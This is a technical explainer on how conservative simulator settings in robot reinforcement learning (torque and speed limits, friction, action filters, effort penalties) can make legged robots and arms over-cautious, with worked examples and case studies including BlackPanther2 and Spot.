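# Over-cautious robot behavior caused by conservative simulator settings

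## Simulator settings and the three ways they can remove a behavior

Many walking robots and robot arms now use controllers trained in simulation. Engineers build a physics model of the robot, use a learning algorithm to train a controller in it by trial and error, and copy the controller onto the real robot. The simulated physics is always somewhat wrong, and a controller can come to depend on the errors. For instance, it may move the robot by vibrating its feet, which wouldn't work on a real floor. To prevent this, engineers cap the simulated motors, smooth the commands, make the ground more slippery, or vary the physics from one practice run to the next. These changes sometimes make the robot over-cautious, so that it shuffles when it could run, stops at a ditch it could jump, or handles a drawer stiffly and slowly.

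It is often hard to tell by watching the robot whether a setting prevented a false movement or removed a real one, because in both cases the robot doesn't make the movement.

### From reward to motor torque

The robot is trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts toward actions that scored well. It does this by adjusting the policy, the function that turns the robot's observations (joint angles and speeds, body tilt, the speed an operator has requested) into commands. The policy is usually a small neural network. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, put the typical size of a walking policy at under 10 million parameters.

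Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, describe the usual reward as a weighted sum:

r = Σ cᵢ rᵢ

The positive terms reward the task, such as matching a requested speed. The negative terms are the effort and smoothness penalties on joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of command. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of r over an episode (one practice run). Engineers commonly choose the weights cᵢ by hand.

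The policy seldom sets motor torque directly. It sends each joint a target angle, and a low-level loop called a PD (proportional–derivative) controller turns the target into torque:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the measured joint angle, q̇ the measured joint speed, k_p the stiffness gain and k_d the damping gain. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot with a stiffness gain of 60 N·m per radian and a damping gain of 1.5 N·m·s per radian. With those gains, a joint at rest half a radian from its target gets 30 N·m of torque. If the joint is moving toward the target at 10 radians per second, damping reduces that torque by 15 N·m.

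The joint normally doesn't reach its target angle; the target is used to control torque. In *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the policies for a quadruped called Jueying controlled how hard each joint pushed by shifting the target relative to the measured angle. A limit on target angles therefore also limits torque. If an engineer forbids targets more than half a radian from the current angle, a joint at rest with Spot's gains can produce at most 30 N·m, however strong its motor.

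The simulator then combines the torques with gravity and the contact forces at the feet to compute the next position and speed of every body part. In the Spot training, the policy issued commands 50 times a second and the controller updated torque 200 times a second, or four times per command. An episode ended after 20 seconds, or sooner if the robot's body or legs hit the ground or it ran off the edge of the terrain. Ha and colleagues report that a simulator running on graphics processors can produce nearly a million state transitions per second, so training can include a vast number of failed attempts. After training, engineers load the policy onto the robot, often with no further learning.

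The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behavior in simulation and its behavior on hardware. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace it to many causes, including battery voltage that drops under load, play in the joints, and contact models that reduce a touching surface to a few points.

### The settings and the exploits they are meant to stop

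An exploit is a behavior that earns reward in simulation by relying on physics that does not hold for the real robot. In a familiar example from Ha and colleagues, the standard humanoid model in the MuJoCo simulator, when rewarded for moving forward, often ends up flicking its joints back and forth at high frequency and gliding along. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a small four-legged research robot, reports a similar exploit from early training, in which the policy jittered the feet and the simulated robot moved forward, but the physical robot could not reproduce it.

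*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) documents a more extreme case, using simulators that neural networks had learned from recordings of flawless walking. The failed policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in those simulators, but in all 80 episodes when tested in physics.

Torque, speed and joint limits keep the policy from relying on performance that the real motors cannot deliver. A simulated motor without limits delivers whatever torque the PD formula yields, and a policy can learn a sprint or a leap that depends on it. A real motor delivers less torque, especially at high speed, a relation that engineers plot as a torque–speed envelope. Torque also scales with battery voltage, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, so even a limit copied correctly from a data sheet can be too high for a robot that is accelerating hard, which is one reason to leave a margin.

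An action filter between the policy and the PD controller passes slow changes of target and removes fast ones, which blocks vibration exploits like those seen in the humanoid and the Ant. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a paper on a robotic fish, direct commands produced an oscillation too rapid for the motor to follow, and the researchers confined their policy to a band-limited command generator instead. They never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish, so the benefit on hardware is plausible but unmeasured. Effort and smoothness penalties serve the same purpose by reducing the reward for fast or forceful motion, without making it impossible.

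Friction and contact settings determine how well a foot or finger grips and how softly two surfaces meet. Engineers lower friction so that the policy cannot rely on grip that a dusty floor lacks. They change contact softness so that the policy cannot move the robot forward by creeping or bouncing. *The Open Ant* adjusted the softness and damping of MuJoCo's contacts until high-frequency commands no longer made the simulated robot slide. Contact errors can also make a correct action fail. In benchmark tests of manipulation, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) found episodes in which the policy placed an object correctly and a false contact in the PhysX physics engine then threw it out. The error was unintentional, but a policy trained with it would have a reason to avoid correct placements.

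Domain randomization varies the simulated physics between episodes. Ha and colleagues list robot mass, friction, motor strength and delay among the quantities that early work on legged robots varied. An exploit that depends on one exact friction value fails in most episodes, so it no longer raises the average reward. Frey and colleagues describe the drawback as a loss of optimality, because the policy settles on an average solution that fits no particular robot or environment.

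### Conservative, truthful and permissive settings

Any of these settings can be too restrictive or too permissive. Let H be the set of motions the hardware can perform and S the set the simulator permits.

- A truthful setting matches measured hardware.
- A conservative setting allows less than the real robot can do, and so removes members of H from S, or it makes the world harsher than it is.
- A permissive setting allows more than the real robot can do, and so adds to S motions that lie outside H.

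Exploits are behaviors in S but not in H. A lost skill is a useful behavior in H that the trained policy does not show, whether or not S contains it.

A setting is conservative if it is stricter than the hardware, even if the simulator's default is stricter still. Replacing an unlimited knee motor with one that has the real motor's measured limits makes the simulator much stricter, but also more accurate. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) did roughly this. It recorded torque and speed at the real robot's knees, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted the simulated limits until the two sets of trajectories resembled each other. *The Open Ant* measured ground friction by standing its robot on a tilted plate of the floor material, and used the resulting coefficient of 0.6 in simulation.

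A default can be permissive without anyone having chosen it. *SKooP* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, notes that the Isaac Gym simulator sets rotor inertia (the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed) to zero by default, and that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. The friction used in SKooP's training ranged from 1.0 to 3.0, which would be permissive for a robot that had to walk on the Ant's floor.

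Whether a friction setting is too conservative also depends on where the robot will work. Miller and colleagues ran Spot on soaped plexiglass and on a rubberized running track. A friction coefficient of 0.3, the bottom of their training range, may be realistic for the plexiglass but is almost certainly too low for the track.

Their work also shows that a simulator can be too conservative in one setting and too permissive in another. They ran an automatic search for the parameter values that made simulated runs most resemble recorded ones. The search began with torque limits of 70 N·m in either direction and no joint friction. For the knee, it ended with limits of +97 and −109 N·m and friction of 0.18 N·m. Judged by that fit, the initial torque limits were too conservative and the initial friction setting was too permissive.

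After retraining with the fitted values, Spot's top speed on hardware rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. The evidence doesn't establish that the extra torque caused this increase, because the search changed torque, speed and friction values together, and Miller and colleagues do not state that the slower policy had trained under the search's starting values. They also say that gaits with a flight phase (a moment with all feet off the ground) had previously failed on the robot, which seems more like poor transfer than over-caution.

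### One jump, lost three ways

A robot may fail to learn a skill because a simulator setting makes the skill impossible (excluded), because the setting makes it earn less reward than a more cautious alternative (unprofitable), or because the robot never discovers it during training (undiscovered).

Take a four-legged robot that runs at 2.5 m/s toward a gap and has to cover 1 m in the air. Treat it as a point mass landing at the height it left, and let the legs push with a constant vertical force F while they extend by d = 0.15 m. With body weight mg and running speed v_x, the vertical take-off speed and the distance covered are

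v_z = √(2 (F/mg − 1) g d)

D = 2 v_x v_z / g

If the real legs can push with 2.5 times body weight, v_z is 2.1 m/s, the flight lasts 0.43 seconds, and the robot travels 1.07 m, barely clearing the gap. Frey and colleagues cite ground forces of up to three times body weight in running quadrupeds, so this force is not unusual.

The simulator excludes the jump if it caps torque so that the legs can push with only 1.8 times body weight. Take-off speed drops to 1.5 m/s and the robot lands after 0.78 m. Neither a different reward nor longer training will produce the crossing, because S does not contain it. Arms lose skills this way too. *Real-IKEA* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators often wrap objects in coarse collision shapes that fill in the hole of a drawer handle, so a gripper cannot hook a finger through it. Policies trained on such shapes pulled by friction instead,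 but hooking appeared when the shapes were accurate.

The jump is unprofitable if the simulator permits it but another choice scores higher. Say that crossing earns 10 points, a fall costs 5, the effort penalty for a jump comes to e, and the robot can always stop at the edge and collect 3 points for staying upright. If a jump succeeds with probability p, jumping wins when

10p − 5(1 − p) − e > 3

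At p = 0.9 and e = 2, the left side is 6.5 and the best policy jumps. Raising the effort penalty e to 6 lowers the left side to 2.5, so the best policy stops at the edge. If the penalty stays at 2 but slippery simulated ground cuts the chance of success to 0.6, the left side is 2 and the best policy again stops. The point values are invented, and the calculation doesn't show how often real training weights cross the threshold. It does show that two different settings can produce the same behavior, and that restoring the wrong one may not change that behavior.

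The reward can remove a behavior even when every physical setting is accurate. Frey and colleagues observe that a reward for tracking a requested speed can be too restrictive for a policy to learn to jump over gaps, probably because a robot preparing to jump briefly departs from that speed and loses reward.

The jump is undiscovered if the simulator permits it and it would score best, but training doesn't find it. Early on, the policy explores through random variation in its target angles. An attempt at the gap might then succeed one time in fifty, and with e = 2 the same sum gives 0.2 − 4.9 − 2 = −6.7, against 3 for stopping. The algorithm shifts the policy toward stopping, so attempts become rarer and too few succeed for it to learn the jump's value. Ha and colleagues write more generally that on hard tasks an initial policy may obtain no useful reward at all. One of their remedies is a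 curriculum, in which the task starts easy and gets harder as the policy improves.

A tight setting makes a behavior harder to discover even when the behavior is still possible. In the example, the jump needs a push of about 2.3 times body weight and the legs can produce at most 2.5, so only a nearly perfect push-off succeeds. With stronger simulated legs, sloppy jumps would also succeed, and training could then refine them.

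A skill can be lost even when the simulator is accurate. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that this can happen with large humanoids because of how they scale. If a robot is enlarged by a factor s, its mass grows as s³ and its limb length as s, so the stiffness gain it needs to hold its joints against gravity grows as s⁴. Motor torque grows only with motor volume, s³. The ratio of gain to available torque therefore grows as s, and on a humanoid twice the size, the same random change to a target angle uses twice the share of the motor's torque. Exploration keeps reaching the torque limit, which makes learning inefficient. Lower gains make learning easier but worsen transfer to hardware.

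One position paper proposes training a policy first in an idealized simulator, with no torque or speed limits, joint friction or delay, and then training a second policy to imitate the resulting motion in a simulator that matches the robot. This method trained Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, to walk, and the final policy ran on the hardware. The paper includes no run of the same task under strict limits from the start, so it is good evidence that the method works but weak evidence that the idealized stage was necessary.

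### Measuring timidity, and why slowness proves little

For legged robots, the simplest measures are top speed and the presence of a flight phase. Stride length is the distance between two successive landings of the same foot, and foot clearance is how high a swinging foot rises above the ground. Speed equals stride length times strides per second, so a robot taking 50 cm strides twice a second and one taking 20 cm strides five times a second both move at 1 m/s. Most onlookers would call the second gait a shuffle, but measuring speed alone would not distinguish it from the first.

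The share of available torque is the torque a joint produces divided by the torque its motor could deliver at that joint speed. If a robot does not cross a gap and has never used more than, say, 40% of its available torque, motor strength is unlikely to be the reason. For arms, suitable measures are contact force and completion time, preferably compared with those of a person doing the same task with the same arm by remote control.

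How much effort a robot uses is not a reliable sign of how cautious or bold it is. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) tested policies on a humanoid carrying a 15 kg load. One policy trained under wide randomization kept its balance in a more conservative posture, but it followed commands less accurately and used more power.

The sim-to-real gap is no substitute for these measures. Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy's performance gap as

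G = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the expected total reward (with later rewards counting for somewhat less) in simulation and on the real robot. A robot that stands still in both has a gap close to zero. A team that tuned its settings only to shrink G could drift toward timid policies and see nothing but improvement in its chosen number.

Slowness has many causes outside the simulator. The operator may have asked for a slow walk. The training commands may have stopped at a certain speed, as Spot's did at 5.5 m/s forward, so that the reward never favored going faster. A heavy load or a wet floor can make a slow gait the right one. The Ant's developers, for example, also ran a simple learning algorithm directly on the physical robot, and it learned a competent walk of 2 to 4 cm/s within about an hour. No simulated torque cap or friction value produced that pace. A more likely explanation is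 that the algorithm could choose from only eight ready-made leg movements, each lasting half a second.

Spot's default controller tops out at 1.6 m/s, although Miller and colleagues later ran the robot at 5.2 m/s. These speeds alone don't show why the default is so much slower, and the maker of a robot for factory work may have good reasons to limit its speed. An engineer who attributes such slowness to over-caution in the simulator needs evidence that the same robot can go faster on the same floor with the same load, and that changing a particular setting restores the speed.

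## Torque, speed and joint limits

The most direct way to weaken a simulated robot is to cap its joints. Once the PD controller has computed a torque τ, the simulator cuts it back to the permitted range before applying it:

τ_applied = max(−τ_max, min(τ, τ_max))

A torque limit caps the torque a joint can apply, so if the policy sends a target angle that calls for more, the excess has no effect. A speed limit either holds the joint below a set rate or reduces its torque as it nears that rate. A position limit stops the joint at a set angle, and many teams add a penalty that starts slightly before that angle.

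A limit changes behavior only if the policy reaches it. Slow walking on flat ground uses a small part of the torque most legged robots can produce, so halving the torque cap might not change the walk. Jumps and sprints reach the cap much sooner.

### What a limit costs a jump

Suppose a robot of mass m pushes straight up with average force F while its legs extend by a distance d. Part of the force only holds the robot up. The rest does work (F − mg)d, which becomes height:

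h = (F/mg − 1) d

Cutting the force by a fraction c therefore lowers the jump by the fraction

c (F/mg) / (F/mg − 1)

which is always more than c. With d = 15 cm, a robot pushing at three times its weight rises 30 cm, and a 20% cut in force brings that down to 21 cm, a loss of 30%. At twice its weight the same cut takes the jump from 15 cm to 9 cm, a loss of 40%. At 1.25 times its weight the robot rises less than 4 cm to begin with, and after the cut it doesn't leave the ground. This is illustrative arithmetic for a point mass and no one's measurement, but it does show why a safety margin that looks modest can be expensive. It also shows why payload matters. A load that raises the robot's mass by half turns a push of three times body weight into a push of twice body weight, so a margin chosen for the empty robot costs more once the robot carries something.

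A 20% lower cap on joint torque usually costs less than a 20% cut in average force, because a leg doesn't need its peak torque throughout the push. Take a 30 kg robot with four legs, each made of two 30 cm segments, pushing with a steady three times its weight over the same 15 cm and leaving the ground with its knees 40° short of straight. Ignoring the mass of the legs, each knee needs:

- 48 N·m at the start, when it is not yet moving
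- 38 N·m halfway, at about 10 rad/s
- 23 N·m at take-off, at about 24 rad/s

The knee torque falls as the leg straightens because the foot's force acts on the knee through a shorter lever arm. For the same reason, the knee has to turn faster to produce each further centimeter of extension. A torque cap of 38 N·m therefore weakens only the first half of the push and reduces the jump's height by about 9%. A speed cap of 15 rad/s stops the push about 3.5 cm early and reduces the height by 23%.

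Position limits affect the jump by restricting d, and height is proportional to d. Spot's knee moves between 14° and 160° from straight, according to Boston Dynamics' *About Spot*. For a leg with two equal segments, confining a policy to the middle 90% of that range would reduce the foot's total travel by about 9%, with nearly all of the loss at the folded end. A jump from a moderate crouch would hardly change. A robot that has to start from a deep crouch, or tuck its legs to clear a tall box, would lose more.

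### One number for torque and one for speed

Most simulators read a robot's joint limits from a description file, often in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF). *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023) points out that this format gives each joint a constant torque limit and a constant speed limit. Robot makers publish such pairs of limits, for example 90 N·m and 16.2 rad/s for the knee of Fourier's N-1 humanoid, and 120 N·m and 12.57 rad/s for a hip joint in Menlo's *Joint Design and Actuation*.

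On a plot of torque against speed, each pair of torque and speed limits forms a rectangle. Its corner is full torque at full speed, which for Menlo's hip is about 1,500 watts from one joint. Motors usually can't reach that corner. Some training setups allow much more power. The example in NVIDIA's *Tutorial 13* gives the leg joints of the H1 humanoid an effort limit of 300 N·m and a velocity limit of 100 rad/s, which puts the corner at 30 kilowatts per joint.

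The configured speed limit may not apply. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot training, has explicit actuators, whose torque its own code computes, and implicit actuators, for which the physics engine does the PD calculation. The H1 example uses implicit actuators. According to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_base_cfg*, velocity_limit has no effect on this type, so raising it would not make an over-cautious robot move faster. The velocity_limit_sim setting controls the speed limit in the physics engine.

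### Deriving the torque–speed envelope

A spinning motor also works as a generator. It produces a voltage, the back-EMF, that opposes the supply and grows with speed. Shin and colleagues start from the voltage equation of a simple electric motor,

V = iR + L (di/dt) + ω/K_v

where i is the current, R the resistance of the windings, L their inductance, ω the motor's speed and K_v its speed constant. If the current changes slowly, the middle term drops out. Torque is roughly proportional to current, τ = K_t i, so

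V ≈ (R/K_t) τ + ω/K_v

The voltage cannot exceed the supply voltage V_bus. Solving for torque gives

τ ≤ (K_t/R)(V_bus − ω/K_v) = τ_stall (1 − ω/ω₀)

Here τ_stall = K_t V_bus/R is the torque that the supply could produce at standstill, and ω₀ = K_v V_bus is the speed at which back-EMF equals the supply voltage, leaving none to produce torque. At low speed, a separate peak torque limit applies first. Shin and colleagues set it at the point where saturation of the motor's iron core makes torque deviate by 20% from proportionality with current. They describe it as a recommended ceiling that protects the windings from overheating, so it is softer than the voltage limit. The envelope is therefore flat up to some speed and then slopes down to zero.

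A hypothetical joint with a stall torque of 200 N·m, a peak torque of 120 N·m and a no-load speed ω₀ of 20 rad/s illustrates the problem with rectangular torque-speed limits. An engineer might set the torque limit to the 120 N·m peak, or to 40 N·m because the motor can deliver that at every speed up to 16 rad/s.

| Joint speed (rad/s) | Motor can deliver (N·m) | Rectangle at peak torque (N·m) | Rectangle safe to 16 rad/s (N·m) |
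|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| 8 | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| 12 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| 16 | 40 | 120 | 40 |

At 16 rad/s, the taller rectangle allows three times the torque the real motor can produce, so a policy can learn a sprint that relies on the excess. The lower rectangle never allows more torque than the motor can produce within its speed range, but it excludes two thirds of the torque available at standstill, where the knee in the jump example needed the most.

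Engineers can make the same mistake with a motor's continuous rating, which is the torque it can hold indefinitely without overheating. This rating makes sense for a robot that has to stand under load all day, but it is a conservative cap for a jump like the one above, where the push-off lasts about an eighth of a second.

Voltage sag can reduce the torque available at high speed without changing the torque available at standstill. If the hypothetical joint's battery voltage drops by 10% under load, the torque available at 16 rad/s falls from 40 to 20 N·m. At standstill it stays at 120 N·m, because the peak-torque cap still applies first. A uniform 20% torque margin would still allow 32 N·m at 16 rad/s, more than the motor could supply, and would remove 24 N·m at standstill that the motor could always supply. A voltage margin would lower the limit only at speeds where sag reduces the available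 torque.

The torque-speed envelope is wider when the motor brakes. Torque then opposes the motion and back-EMF adds to the supply voltage, so in principle the example joint can drive with only 40 N·m at 16 rad/s but brake with the full 120 N·m. A simulator that applied the driving limit to braking as well would underestimate the robot's ability to absorb a landing. Shin and colleagues note that earlier work on acrobatic motions for the MIT Humanoid modeled only the driving region.

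In some joints, the torque limit depends on the joint's angle as well as its speed. A ball screw and a push-rod drive Spot's knee, and Boston Dynamics' *Supplemental Data* explains that this linkage is strongest in the middle of its range and weakest when the knee is fully bent or fully straight. A constant limit taken from the middle of the range would be too high at both ends, and one taken from the ends would be too low in the middle. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd_cfg* describes an actuator model for such joints that looks up the torque limit in a table of joint angles.

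### A tighter limit and a faster robot: BlackPanther2

The best evidence that a stricter limit can help comes from BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped built for sprinting. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* that the straight sloping line derived above is itself too loose at very high speed.

Their refinement concerns a voltage that the simple equation leaves out. Engineers describe this kind of motor in coordinates that turn with the rotor. The current along one axis, q, produces torque, and the other axis, d, lines up with the rotor's magnetic flux. The controller holds the d-axis current at zero, so it is tempting to treat the d-axis voltage as zero too. It isn't, because the torque-producing current flows through an inductance in a turning frame:

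v_d = −N ω L_q i_q

v_q = R_s i_q + N ω ψ_m

N is the number of pole pairs, L_q the inductance, R_s the winding resistance and ψ_m the magnet's flux. The two voltages combine like the sides of a right triangle, and together they have to fit within the supply:

v_d² + v_q² ≤ (γ V_bus/√3)²

Tao and colleagues set γ to 0.95 to leave a small margin. The d-axis voltage grows with speed times current, so it has little effect in ordinary walking. If it takes 30% of the available voltage, 95% remains for the q axis, falling to 80% if it takes 60%. The model also reduces torque near the top of the range, where the iron core saturates, using a correction they fitted to measured torque and current.

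They then trained several policies in the Isaac Gym simulator, with the same reward terms, command range and training budget, and ran them in MuJoCo. They varied the motor limits and how training chose the requested speed. Their adaptive schedule keeps each new request within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, while uniform sampling draws requests from the whole range. "Wobble" in the table is accumulated pitching and rolling, relative to the full method.

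| Motor limits in training | Speed requests | Top speed (m/s) | Wobble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined envelope | Adaptive | 12.4 | 1.00 |
| Simplified motor model | Adaptive | 11.7 | 1.07 |
| Rectangle | Adaptive | 11.0 | 1.21 |
| Refined envelope | Uniform | 11.0 | 1.45 |
| Rectangle | Uniform | 9.4 | 0.88 |

With the adaptive schedule in place, each looser set of limits produced a slower robot. Tao and colleagues explain that a policy trained with too much torque at high speed comes to depend on it. When the realistic limit then reduces the torque, the legs can't deliver the power the gait requires, and the body starts to pitch. The robot trained with the stricter, refined limit ran faster because training had searched only among gaits the motors could sustain. The 9.4 m/s policy combined the rectangular limit with uniform requests, so its whole deficit shouldn't be attributed to the rectangle.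 Switching to uniform requests alone reduced speed as much as switching to the rectangle alone.

This comparison is weaker evidence because it is a sim-to-sim test. Tao and colleagues describe the MuJoCo runs as having realistic dynamic constraints. If those included the refined envelope, as seems likely, only the refined policy was tested under the limits it had trained with. Its better result shows that training and testing limits should match, but doesn't independently show that the refined limits match the motors. Tao and colleagues also report a single speed per variant, with no spread across repeated training runs, so the 0.7 m/s difference between the refined and simplified models could be partly luck.

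A second simulator isn't always closer to reality than the first. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, ran one policy on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped and compared its scores with those from MuJoCo and from Isaac Gym, where it had trained. MuJoCo predicted motor power better, with an average error of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.049 for Isaac Gym. But it was worse at predicting how well the robot kept to a requested linear speed, with an error of 0.087 against 0.022. The tests only covered speeds up to 1 m/s, well below a sprint, but they are a reason not to rely on a top speed measured in MuJoCo.

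The hardware results make the refined envelope more credible. The full method reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors on concrete, where BlackPanther2 covered 100 m in 11.67 seconds. During the outdoor sprint, the hip motors, especially in the hind legs, ran near their limits, and their measured torques and speeds closely matched the simulated ones. Tao and colleagues give no hardware speeds for the other variants, but a hardware comparison exists for another quadruped, KAIST Hound, which ran at 6.5 m/s with a torque–speed envelope in training and at 4.5 m/s without one.

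An accurate limit can also go out of date. Tao and colleagues suggest that flux weakening, a way of driving the motor that offsets part of its back-EMF, could enlarge the operating envelope without new hardware. If a team made that change but kept the old limits in simulation, those limits would now be too conservative. They also observed in simulation that relaxing the hip limits reduced the load on the knees, so the joint that looks overloaded may not be the one with the wrong limit.

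### What the Spot fit shows

Spot's speed rose from about 3.8 to 5.2 m/s after Miller and colleagues fitted its simulator to recorded runs. This at first looks like the opposite kind of case, in which looser limits made the robot faster. To make the recordings, the researchers ran four command sequences five times each on the robot, including running at 4 m/s and moving at 1.5 m/s in each of six directions. They gave simulated robots the same commands and compared joint positions, joint speeds and policy actions.

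The researchers compared the overall distributions of the simulated and real data, using two statistical distances. One of these, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much one distribution has to shift to take the shape of the other. They didn't compare the runs moment by moment because small errors add up, and a simulated robot soon drifts away from the real one even if its physics is nearly right. An evolutionary search algorithm called CMA-ES then tried ten sets of parameters per round for 100 rounds, moving toward the sets with the smallest distance. Each set had eight parameters, two for joint friction and six for the torque–speed curve.

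The search raised the torque limits but also changed the other torque–speed parameters, and the change in the curve's shape may matter more than the change in its peak.

| Parameter | Starting guess | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Torque limits (N·m) | ±70 | +97.0, −108.8 |
| Speed limits (rad/s) | ±20 | +25.0, −22.2 |
| Speed where the torque and speed limits meet (rad/s) | 0 | +9.5, −8.3 |
| Hip friction (N·m) | 0 | 0.008 |
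| Knee friction (N·m) | 0 | 0.18 |

If the third row marks the speed at which available torque begins to fall, then the starting guess had torque falling linearly from 70 N·m at standstill to zero. At 10 rad/s it would have allowed 35 N·m, while the fitted curve allows about 94. The starting guess would then have been far more conservative than the increase from 70 to 97 N·m suggests.

Spot's slower baseline policy seems to have been trained in a simulator that allowed too much torque, at least in the part of the curve that the policy used. In the early deployments, Miller and colleagues measured less torque than they expected, the legs swung forward too slowly, and the joints overshot. This suggests that the baseline was more like the rectangle-trained policies of BlackPanther2 than like a policy limited by overly low torque settings. Such settings could explain its slower speed only if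 it was trained under the starting guess, but Miller and colleagues say only that it used default values and had been trained "without our modeling".

Even with the baseline's limits known, the improvement couldn't be attributed to the torque curve alone, because Miller and colleagues also changed the friction and made small adjustments to the reward weights before retraining. Knee friction of 0.18 N·m is tiny compared with 97 N·m, so the torque curve may well have had the larger effect, but no run tested the two separately. The 1.6 m/s figure for Spot's factory controller isn't evidence about simulator settings, because it comes from a separate controller.

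The fitted curve applies only to Spot's knees, where the simulator used the lower of this curve and the angle-dependent limit from Boston Dynamics' documentation. The hips kept constant torque limits. For the hips, Boston Dynamics lists a gear ratio of 51 and a maximum motor torque of 0.88, which comes to about 45 N·m at the joint if the figure is in newton-meters and the gears lose no torque. A limit of 70 N·m would therefore have been conservative for the knee in the middle of its range and permissive for the hip. Both policies also had trouble producing enough torque to swing the legs forward at speed. Miller and colleagues attribute this to power distribution limits they hadn't modeled, which separate caps on each joint can't represent because the joints share a power supply.

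### Limits below what the hardware can do

The claim that over-tight limits make real robots timid rests mostly on mechanics. The mechanics is sound for a binding limit, but it can't predict how much performance a learning algorithm would recover by finding a different gait. A team could settle the question by measuring a robot's real torque–speed envelope, training the same policy at, say, 100%, 80% and 60% of it, and running all the versions on hardware. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. The comparisons on BlackPanther2 and KAIST Hound test limits that are too loose, and the Spot fit changes several things at once from an uncertain baseline.

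The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on simulated characters, summarized in *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020). Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied a character's default torque limits by factors between 0.6 and 1.6 and trained policies at each level. Policies with higher limits earned more reward. As the factor fell, training got stuck in a poor solution more often, and below some threshold the character failed to walk. The default limits are not ratings of any physical motor, so a factor of 0.6 doesn't mean 60% of what a robot could do, and part of the extra reward at 1.6 may have come from movements that no hardware could reproduce.

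Getting stuck is different from gradually losing speed. Reda and colleagues think that low limits make efficient ways of moving much harder to discover. They describe a similar problem in their own experiments with PD control. The policy easily finds one constant set of target angles that keeps the character standing, then collects the reward for staying upright without taking a step. If low torque makes early attempts at walking fail, only that reward remains, so a robot could stand still even when the torque limit leaves it strong enough to walk.

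High limits also had a drawback, as they tended to produce unnatural movement. Reda and colleagues suggest starting training with generous limits and gradually lowering them, so that the policy first finds a good gait and then learns to perform it with less torque. For a robot, it is natural to stop lowering the limits when they reach the measured envelope.

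## Command filters and smoothness penalties

Even with the motor's full torque–speed envelope available, a policy can move too cautiously because engineers also filter its commands and penalize effort and abrupt changes.

### What a first-order filter keeps and delays

The simplest action filter continuously moves its output toward the latest command, at a rate proportional to the remaining distance. If x is the policy's target angle, y the filtered target that reaches the PD controller and f_c the cut-off frequency, then

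dy/dt = 2π f_c (x − y)

When the policy swings its target back and forth f times per second, the filtered target swings at the same rate, but with its amplitude multiplied by the gain

G = 1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²)

and with a phase lag of

φ = arctan(f/f_c)

where 360° is one full swing. At the cut-off frequency itself, 71% of the amplitude survives and the lag is 45°.

With a cut-off of 5 Hz, a trot at 1.67 strides per second keeps about 95% of its amplitude and lags by 18°. A quicker gait at 3.5 strides per second keeps 82% and lags by 35°. Both lags amount to about 30 milliseconds. The table gives the same calculation for other cut-offs. Its second column lists the time the filter needs to complete 63% of a sudden change.

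| Cut-off (Hz) | Time for 63% of a change (ms) | 1.67 Hz trot: amplitude, lag | 3.5 Hz gait: amplitude, lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 99%, 9° | 94%, 19° |
| 5 | 32 | 95%, 18° | 82%, 35° |
| 4 | 40 | 92%, 23° | 75%, 41° |
| 3 | 53 | 87%, 29° | 65%, 49° |
| 1 | 159 | 51%, 59° | 27%, 74° |

Pulling a foot up quickly after push-off requires motion components at several times the stride frequency, and the filter weakens these more than the stride frequency itself. For a stride frequency of 3.5 Hz, a 5 Hz filter keeps only 43% of the amplitude at three times that frequency (10.5 Hz).

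The same filter suppresses vibration surprisingly little. A policy that issues 25 commands a second can complete at most 12.5 back-and-forth swings a second, and at that frequency a 5 Hz first-order filter still passes 37% of the amplitude. The policy could offset some of that loss by commanding larger swings, so the filter makes a vibration exploit harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Why 30 milliseconds can matter more than 18% of the amplitude

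A policy can make up for lost amplitude by issuing larger commands. If the filter keeps 82% of a swing's amplitude, commands 22% larger restore the full swing, provided that the targets stay within their limits. In a steady gait, the policy can also make up for lag by issuing each command a little early, but it can't do this when something unexpected happens.

Suppose a robot is coming down at 1 m/s and its foot lands 30 ms early, on a ledge 3 cm higher than expected. The PD controller reacts at once, because the ground pushes the joint away from its target and the joint's stiffness and damping resist. But that target was set for a leg still in the air. After the policy detects the contact and sends a new target, a 5 Hz filter takes another 32 ms to pass on 63% of the change. The body can sink about 3 cm in that time, a fifth of the 15 cm of leg travel in the earlier jump example.

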